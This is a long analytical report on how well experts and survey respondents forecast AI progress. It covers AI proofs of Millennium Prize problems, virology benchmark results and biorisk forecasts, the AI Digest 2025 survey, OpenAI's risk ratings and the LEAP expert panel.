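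Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He later called this "woefully off". He said he had not expected AI to master the FrontierMath benchmark so fast, and had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict this kind of progress. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of claims about AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd says Schmidt was right.

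OpenAI announced its solution in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the survey's median forecast. Todd's 7% gives a Brier score of 0.86, while the panel's median of 60% gives 0.16, which looks respectable.

The panel probably did no better on timing, however. Suppose the median expert had spread the risk evenly over the fifteen years to 2040. The chance in any single year would then have been

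$$1 - (1-0.60)^{1/15} \approx 5.9\%.$$

Even on this generous reading, the forecast therefore implied roughly a one-in-seventeen chance of a solution within about a year. Most experts presumably expected AI to improve, and would have put more of the probability in the 2030s and less at the start. A yes/no question with a distant deadline doesn't penalize a forecaster when the event happens fourteen years early. The researchers in the survey had to give dates, or probabilities at several dates, which exposed their error.

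### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) appeared on 8 September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density with velocity *u*, pressure *p*, viscosity *ν* and an outside force *f*, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

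The first equation is Newton's second law for the fluid, and the second keeps its volume constant. Mathematicians had not known whether a fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so, or whether it can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time even though viscosity tends to smooth the motion out.

The Clay Institute's official description has four versions, and a proof of any one settles the problem. In versions A and B, the motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts. In versions C and D, the motion can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's system proved C and D. It found a fluid, initially at rest, in which a vortex spirals inward and stretches out while spinning ever faster, even though the force on the fluid stays smooth and the fluid's total energy stays finite.

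OpenAI's researchers gave the different versions of the problem to separate groups of AI agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. After a smaller group settled a related question about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to this one. They also passed the most useful findings between groups. The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first one started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

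Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total 880,000 hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work. The true total was smaller if the group started with fewer agents. Litt's remark that research takes months or years was correct for a person, but a company can run many agents in parallel and do years of work in days. Forecasters who based their estimates on how long a mathematician takes had little reason to expect that.

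The announcement also brought a dispute over credit. OpenAI began work on the problem on 1 September after hearing a rumour about two Millennium problems. It later traced the rumour to Levent Alpöge of its rival Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had been working on the equations with an outside force but no viscosity. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that the two were using a particular method. OpenAI denied seeing their work before they published it and recognised their priority on their own result. The dispute does not affect whether AI solved the problem.

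### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for *s* above 1 is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s}$$

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero of the function, apart from the known ones at the negative even numbers, has real part 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to any large number stays very close to a simple estimate.

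In August 2026 an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It did raise the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a fair description of the mathematics, since a proof must cover all the zeros, but within little more than three months it was out of date as a guide to when AI would prove the hypothesis.

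On 20 November Alpöge posted, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). He released about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main mathematics library, endorsed the proof (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

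Nobody has a human-readable version of the proof. Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The proof is sound without it, because Lean checks every step and experts need only confirm that the formal statement matches what Riemann meant.

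The two proofs also differ in how much people contributed, which matters for any question about whether AI did the work alone. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and directed the agents' effort, but the agents found the argument. Alpöge guided the search himself, starting from a simpler setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the work. The expert panel's wording, "solve or substantially assist", covers both proofs. A Metaculus question, listed beside *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), requires an AI "operating independently". Alpöge's proof would probably not meet that condition, and whether OpenAI's would is debatable.

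### Why a solved problem can stay officially open

The same Metaculus question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed outlet. The Clay Institute's prize rules are stricter, requiring publication in a refereed journal of worldwide standing or an outlet that its scientific advisers accept as equivalent. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians in general must have accepted the solution, before the advisers decide whether to examine it in detail with the help of a special committee.

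The Clay Mathematics Institute can take years to award a prize after a proof appears. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded him the prize, which he refused, in 2010.

For Navier–Stokes, the prize rules treat a proof that the fluid can break down as equal to a proof that it cannot, so the direction of OpenAI's result doesn't matter. But if a journal published the proof in early 2027, the two-year wait would end in early 2029. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. The Riemann proof could take longer, because the wait starts only at publication and a journal cannot referee 17 million lines of code in the ordinary way.

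A forecasting question that waits for the prize would therefore resolve No for any deadline before late 2028, whatever AI had proved by then. Someone who gave 7% to a prize by December 2027 would look much better calibrated than someone who gave 90%, although the second person understood the progress of AI far better. The panel's deadline of 2040 leaves the institute ample time to act. For shorter deadlines, a question could instead resolve on acceptance by the maintainers of Lean's library, which took one day for the Riemann hypothesis.

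## The 2025 forecasts of AI performance in virology

Biosecurity researchers worry that AI could make it more likely that someone starts an epidemic, by accident or on purpose. They don't want to wait for an epidemic to find out, so they look for earlier signs of the risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts of when AI would match a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The typical respondent expected this to happen after 2030. AI did so in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

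### The test and the forecasters

The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions, written and reviewed by virologists, about laboratory methods and what has probably gone wrong in an experiment. The writers left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one recent model's score, treats the test as a measure of practical knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish. It also notes that 172 of the questions need images, so a text-only model can attempt the other 107.

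TIME reported that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks that work on biosecurity. According to the institute's paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The organisers chose the experts for their knowledge of viruses and weapons, and most had no particular reason to follow AI closely.

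Respondents considered thirteen scenarios in which AI reached a new capability. For the virology test, the institute set the threshold at the score of the best of five teams of virologists, which is higher than that of a typical specialist working alone.

### Overtaken at once

Most experts thought that AI would reach the capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent's date for the virology test was after 2030. The institute says that both experts and superforecasters expected AI to reach that capability around then, so both groups seem to have forecast this question poorly.

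In April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, the non-profit organisation that made the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team. The survey's results had prompted this comparison, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The respondents had therefore forecast when AI would pass a human score before the researchers had compared any model's score with it. TIME reports that the respondents also didn't know SecureBio was already testing AI systems on the same questions. People who forecast scores on MATH or FrontierMath, by contrast, knew the current record.

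*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) supports the result, though with an easier comparison. It tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. The comparison left out the image questions and did not use the best of five teams, so it could not have settled the institute's question. Respondents could still have extended the steep trend in scores if they had been shown it.

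How surprised should they have been? Take someone whose median date was the start of 2031, six years away, and who thought the event equally likely to happen at any time. That person's probability of its happening within the first four months was

$$1 - 0.5^{\frac{1/3}{6}} \approx 3.8\%.$$

Someone who expected AI to improve steadily would have assigned less probability than that to the first few months. But a median alone isn't enough to work out how much less. A person could even have given a 30% chance that AI was already good enough and still had a median after 2030.

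The forecasts proved wrong so quickly that respondents probably misjudged mainly what AI could already do, and to a lesser extent how fast it would improve. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, so a version of the model existed while people were filling in the survey. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 had made a cruder version of the same mistake about poker.

The early result also provides little evidence about the other scenarios. If something forecast for 2030 happens in 2025, the forecast was too late, but nobody can show that a forecast of 2030 was too early until that year has passed. The institute thinks AI has probably reached one more of the scenarios, which is giving strong answers to long questions about biological risk.

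### Risk estimates that nobody can score yet

The institute's other question was about danger. It asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first with no conditions and then on the assumption that AI had reached a given capability by early 2026. These are the median experts' answers, and the superforecasters' were similar:

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
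|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The first safeguard was for developers to keep their strongest models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The second was a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

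TIME's headline was that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. Experts had put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the test, and it passed. Only the capability forecast has an outcome, and it was wrong by at least five years. That error doesn't show whether the risk forecast is right, although people who misjudged what AI could do may also have misjudged what would follow from it.

Even 2028 will settle very little. Compare someone who says 0.3% with someone who says 1.5%. If the year passes without such an epidemic, the evidence favours the lower figure by a factor of

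$$\frac{1-0.003}{1-0.015} \approx 1.012.$$

About ninety years without an epidemic would favour the lower figure by a factor of three. An epidemic would favour the higher figure by a factor of five, but people might argue for years about whether humans had caused it.

There are already two reasons to doubt the fivefold rise. One is that the table shows a slightly lower median risk for a world where half of all non-experts can make influenza virus than for one where AI does well on a troubleshooting test, although the first ought to be far more dangerous. Medians of small groups are noisy, so the order may be due to chance. Still, it suggests that respondents read a great deal into the test result, perhaps as a sign that AI in general was progressing much faster than they had thought.

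The other comes from a later survey, which Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. In the second half of 2025, after o3's result was public, the institute asked 77 forecasters a nearly identical risk question. Their median answer was 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly wider and also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. If people had really believed that passing the test multiplied the risk by five, the new answer should have been nearer 1.5%. The two groups were not the same, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to raise their estimate as they had said they would. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the original respondents again.

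*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also estimates risk from AI capabilities, giving figures from 0.15% to 1.0% a year and stressing how uncertain they are. The institute helped with a forecasting survey for the paper, so it is not an independent check.

### From test answers to laboratory work

A test score indicates danger only if a novice can get the knowledge out of the model and then use it in a laboratory. Researchers have now studied both steps. They call the extra ability that AI gives a person "uplift".

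The evidence for the first step is strong. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. The models working alone often outperformed the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' abilities.

The second step looks much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran for the non-profit Active Site from June to August 2025. They put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in a working laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone got objectives but no instructions on how to reach them. Half could use the internet with AI blocked, while the other half could also use the leading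 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. These included o3, which had matched the virologists a few months before.

The main measure was how many people completed three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have greatly reduced the rate or more than doubled it.

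Other results were more favorable to AI. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results fit a modest benefit best, and they do not fit the idea that AI had given novices the skills of a virologist.

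A model that matches experts may have helped beginners so little because, as Hong and colleagues point out, experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show careful technique. Most questions on the virology test come with an image, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Poor use of the models can't be the whole explanation, since neither heavier use nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells.

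The trial does not measure the real danger either. The researchers supplied the materials and the laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than it would be for someone acting alone. The trial also lasted only eight weeks and used models from mid-2025.

### Forecasting the trial

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict them. This time the errors ran the other way:

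| Median forecast of people completing the three tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the superforecasters and the virologists. Although the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from AI, it was large enough to give strong evidence that these forecasts were too high. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would have occurred in about one in 280 trials. A rate of 27% fits the result far worse.

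Superforecasters did best here, after trailing the experts on all four AI questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The groups are small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, though the ranking held in more than three quarters of the resamples the institute ran. The virologists did worse mostly because they misjudged how well a novice could do without AI. They predicted a smaller effect from AI itself than any other group did. Their two medians imply that AI would raise success by a third, close to the trial's pooled estimate of 1.32 for the three central tasks, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

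After seeing the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. For the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median risk of 0.7%. This hypothetical fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled the original 0.3% estimate, whereas in the first survey a good score on a knowledge test had multiplied the estimated risk by five.

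### What the question was meant to track

The virology forecast resolved clearly as a question about a test score, since the model reached the required score and nobody has seriously disputed that. The institute sometimes describes the threshold as matching the best team and sometimes as outperforming it, but the difference hardly matters because the forecasts placed this result more than five years away.

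The result did not settle how much practical help, or uplift, AI gives, but readers have confused test scores with uplift. Forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI's own biological and chemical risk rating would rise, and it did. To explain their low estimate, Epoch AI cited a study in which experts and superforecasters had drastically underestimated uplift. This appears to have been the institute's study. If so, the respondents had underestimated a model's score, not uplift. When forecasters did predict uplift in a laboratory, they overestimated it. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists how advances in AI "translate to actual risk" among the things its staff still want to understand.

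A trial is a better basis for such a question, but it is slow. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their last session, and by then the companies had replaced the models they had tested. The forecasters expect little change from a repeat with newer models, with a median forecast of 7% success with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 are between 6% and 7.5%. In a trial of the same size, only one possible result falls in that range, five successes out of 77, and chance alone would move the figure by about three percentage points either way. The narrow range shows how closely people agree once they have all seen the same number, but it is not evidence that they know what the next models can do.

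## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

Most of the 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey at the end of 2024 had studied or worked on AI, unlike most respondents to the virology survey. Many found the survey through an AI newsletter. They forecast five benchmark scores for the end of 2025, four of OpenAI's risk ratings, the revenue of three AI companies, and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's biggest problem. Their benchmark forecasts were mostly good, though one was too high. They underestimated revenue by almost half.

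### Who answered

According to Epoch AI, 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about one respondent in seven had more than five years of it. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had given it a 50% chance by 2047, but their definition covered all tasks, while the one Binksmith and colleagues used covered only cognitive tasks. Three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

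These views are common among people who work on AI safety but unusual elsewhere, so the survey is a useful check on whether people who expect fast progress exaggerate it.

Ajeya Cotra came third. Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and had the final say on resolutions, so he kept his name off the public leaderboard.

### Five benchmarks

RE-Bench comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. It has seven open-ended problems in machine learning, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. The starting code scores 0, an expert's solution scores 1, and a better one can score above 1. Skilled engineers had a median score of 0.66 after eight hours, and those at the 90th percentile reached 1.22.

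SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems reported in Python software. The AI edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. Cybench's tasks come from four professional hacking competitions, where the fastest team took between two minutes and almost 25 hours, depending on the task. OSWorld tests whether an AI can do small jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document or updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. Computer science students who had never seen the OSWorld tasks completed 72.4% of them.

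Each forecast in the table is the median of the respondents' own medians. The last column gives the share of their 80% intervals that contained the result.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
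| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

### Why Cybench was too low and SWE-bench too high

The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI found two likely causes in the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave. Some stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extend the trend in scores. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

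The survey's notes probably contributed too. They gave the record as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model, which the organisers did not know at the time. The log-odds scale allows a rough correction. With *L*(*s*) for the log-odds of a score *s*, the median forecast implied a gain of

$$L(0.62) - L(0.35) = 1.11.$$

The same gain from the correct starting point would have given

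$$L(s) = L(0.45) + 1.11 = 0.91, \qquad s \approx 71\%,$$

which closes nearly half the gap to the actual 82%.

Some respondents started their SWE-bench Verified forecasts from too high a figure, the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, and reasoned that scores tend to climb quickly from there. OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts, which the survey's rules did not allow, and the best score that counted in December 2024 was 62%. A forecast of 88% from a start of 71.7% implies a log-odds gain of 1.06. The same gain from 62% leads to about 83%, two points above the result. The high starting figure can't explain every high forecast, since some respondents were still reasoning from 55%.

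Respondents also argued that companies train their models specifically to do well on SWE-bench Verified, and that it suits models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI agreed with both points and found it puzzling that scores had not come closer to 90%. Faulty problems make up only about 5 to 10% of the benchmark, so they do not seem to explain the shortfall. On Epoch AI's own runs, all the models together had solved 87% of the problems, so the median respondent had expected one system to solve slightly more than all of those models combined. The scenario *AI 2027* also forecast too high a score, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

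The errors on SWE-bench (seven points) and OSWorld (nearly 13 points) are almost equal on the log-odds scale, at 0.55 and 0.57. That scale gives more weight to points near the top, where each extra point is harder to gain.

### The effect of o3

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks in. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people forecast before the announcement and 275 after it.

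On FrontierMath, the median forecast was roughly 10% among people who answered before o3 and roughly 50% among those who answered after it. The first was about 30 points below the eventual result and the second about 10 points above it. These errors cancelled out, so the combined median of 40% was almost exactly right. If the organisers had opened the survey a month later, they would probably have published a forecast of about 50%, and people would have remembered it as an example of AI enthusiasts expecting too much.

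Epoch AI's reviewer had also expected too high a score. In May 2025, the reviewer forecast a score clearly above 50% and thought 75% would have been reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that mastered both groups would score 75%. But the difficulty levels did not separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't, partly because models sometimes guessed an answer from an informal argument. The reviewer also thought that the jump from 2% to about 25% had influenced the forecast too much. Todd reports that the score passed 75% in 2026 and had reached 94% by September.

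People who forecast after o3 was announced had an advantage overall. They made up two thirds of the field but took 33 of the top 40 places. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st on the leaderboard but eighth among those who forecast before the announcement. Cotra's third place is more impressive because she forecast on 13 December, about a week before the announcement.

### Short timelines and long ones

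People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they scored no better on the benchmark questions. Their average score was −0.014, against 0.059 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). Scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2.

The AI Futures Project suggested that, since the respondents were about right on benchmarks, their median date of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence might naively be on track too. But respondents who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the results give little reason to prefer one date over the other. Some people also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think that machines able to do every job are decades away, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters.

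### Revenue, public concern and the intervals

Annualised revenue is a month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead, which would be lower because the companies were growing fast. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had misread the question this way, but this did not change her forecast of $17 billion because she had multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected. Of the 33 respondents who explained their reasoning, only two clearly meant the total for the year.

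The starting figure was also out of date. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the companies' combined figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion, not $4.7 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 16/4.7, or 3.4. From the correct starting point, that gives

$$6.4 \times 3.4 \approx 22 \text{ billion dollars},$$

which is still more than a quarter too low. Actual growth was about 4.8-fold. The survey's notes mentioned that OpenAI itself projected $11.6 billion of revenue for the whole of 2025, so a forecast of $16 billion for three companies may have looked generous.

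Metaculus ran the same question. In March 2025, the median of nine forecasters was $17.5 billion, according to *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024). By August, the estimate from 13 forecasters was $29.9 billion, very close to the result.

The respondents overestimated public concern about technology. The polling company Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem. Under the survey's rules, which appear on Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, the result is the average of the last four monthly polls of the year. Some of the respondents who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to cause a surge in concern. Many others may have chosen a round number. The respondents also underestimated AI revenue.

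The forecasters' stated uncertainty was about right on average. Across the seven questions in the table, 702 of 906 intervals contained the result, or 77%, close to the intended 80%. In the first year of the Hypermind contest, by contrast, two of the four results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. The share for any single question is weaker evidence of calibration, because one surprising result can put many intervals wrong at once, as happened with revenue. Giving an interval was optional, and on RE-Bench only 149 of the 380 people who answered gave a valid one. Those 149 may have been the more careful forecasters.

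### OpenAI's ratings of its own models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy it published in 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four risk areas. Respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would report a higher rating, measured before any safeguards, by the end of 2025.

| Area of risk | Starting rating | Rating needed | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
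| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium | High | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | None |

The three resolved questions give an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Most of that score came from the third question. Many respondents thought models would struggle to help an expert invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI considers them correct. But OpenAI's definition of a high rating also covered a model that gave anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a threat. Epoch AI says GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

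In April 2025, OpenAI replaced its four risk areas with three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Deep Research and o3-mini had already received medium ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy, so those questions had resolved. Binksmith and colleagues announced in May that the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear question would resolve as ambiguous, because the new framework tracked that risk differently. The final results instead count it as a Yes. An ambiguous resolution would have left the respondents' worst forecast on the ratings out of the results.

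The persuasion question disappeared because OpenAI had decided to handle that risk outside the framework, through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Forecasters on the other questions were also predicting OpenAI's decisions as much as the models' abilities, because the company wrote the definitions, ran the tests, and could change either.

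### Scores that were hard to pin down

Epoch AI first reported 66.3% for OSWorld and later raised it to 72.6%, which increased the forecast's error from 6 points to nearly 13. OSWorld's maintainers also keep changing the benchmark. In July 2025, they changed most of the tasks, and they have since rewritten the instructions for about 10% of them. Another 10% rely on live data from the web. The 72.6% is almost equal to the students' 72.4%, but the students worked on the original tasks, so this isn't good evidence that AI had caught up with them.

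The RE-Bench question called for a score on all seven original tasks. The score of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five. Suppose the average on the other two had been anywhere between 0.6, about the 2024 record for the whole benchmark, and 1.5. The score on all seven would then have been between

$$\frac{5(1.13) + 2(0.6)}{7} \approx 0.98 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5(1.13) + 2(1.5)}{7} \approx 1.24.$$

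The forecast of 1.1 is in the middle of that range, so it was probably good, but the measurement is too imprecise to support the apparent error of 0.03. Epoch AI also thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if someone had tested them. Some respondents mistakenly forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximums for the seven tasks.

FrontierMath had a different problem, because its starting and final scores came from different testers. The 24% for o3 was the organisers' estimate from OpenAI's figures, adjusted for the limit on computing costs. The final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose own best score for o3 was only 18.7%. By Epoch AI's measurements, the gain after o3 was 22 points instead of about 17. A forecaster who correctly predicted that gain but started from 24% would have forecast a final score about five points too high.

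Even the Cybench score was incomplete, because Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of the 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, or 82%. Counting the missing task as a failure would give 80%. The difference did not affect Manifold's question *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, because both figures fell in the 75 to 85% range.

### The survey for 2026

The organisers ran a new survey that closed on 25 January 2026. It has fewer questions about single benchmarks that might saturate within the year. One question concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single number. Gemini 3 Pro held the record at the end of 2025 with a score of 154, and Epoch AI found that the record had risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. Continuing that trend for another year gives 168, and Cotra forecast 169.

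In April 2026, traders expected a higher score than Cotra did. Prices on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174. Forecasters on a separate Metaculus question had also just overshot, expecting 164 by the end of April when the result was 159. Later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In October, Epoch AI gave both Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon 166, behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which tied for first. By November, the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). With less than four weeks of the year left, Cotra's forecast looks much closer than the traders'.

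Fable 5.1's score rose by two points between the two reports, presumably because Epoch AI re-estimates the index as it adds results. Such changes complicate resolving the question, so the rules use the latest official scores. Lifland can adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous if their meaning changes.

Another question concerns METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Respondents forecast how quickly it doubles. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* explains the calculation. Take the models that set a record in the previous twelve months, fit a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons against release date, and compute

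$$\text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{\text{slope of the line}}.$$

Using several models makes the estimate less dependent on one lucky measurement, but also makes it sensitive to the scores from late 2025. METR revised those scores upward, so growth during 2026 will look slower than it would have before the revision. The traders' median forecast was a doubling time of about four months. Cotra forecast 24 hours at a 50% success rate, up from 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies a doubling time of a little over five months.

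The 2026 survey also replaces a question about public concern with one about whether Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In the last poll before the survey, the drawbacks led by 11 points, according to Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*. If the pollster YouGov runs no comparable poll in the second half of the year, the question will not be resolved.

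Cotra's revenue forecast for 2025 was too low. She forecast much more for December 2026, $110 billion for the same three companies, but that will probably be too low as well, since Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. She also listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of 2026, and expected to be right about four of them. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. That forecast looks doubtful, because Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October.

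## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute selects the panel's members, whereas the AI Digest survey included whoever answered its invitation, and most of those respondents expected fast progress. LEAP's members answer a survey every month, and more surveys are planned through 2028. Most of the questions resolve in 2030 or later, but AI has already passed several of the panel's forecasts for 2026 and two for 2030.

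### Who is on the panel

Of the 339 experts, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in industry and 68 are economists. More than half the computer scientists and about four fifths of the economists are professors. Only 20 of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which means few panellists could know what an unreleased model can do.

About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also take part. The public group is mostly people who were especially engaged in earlier studies, and the organisers weight their answers to match the population.

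Murphy and colleagues wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so their panel differs from the volunteers in the 2022 tournament. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

The experts' fields made little difference to their forecasts. The organisers compared each pair of expert groups on every question where the answer clearly implied faster or slower progress, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people in the industry. The public differed more from the experts, expecting less progress in 71% of cases and more in 21%.

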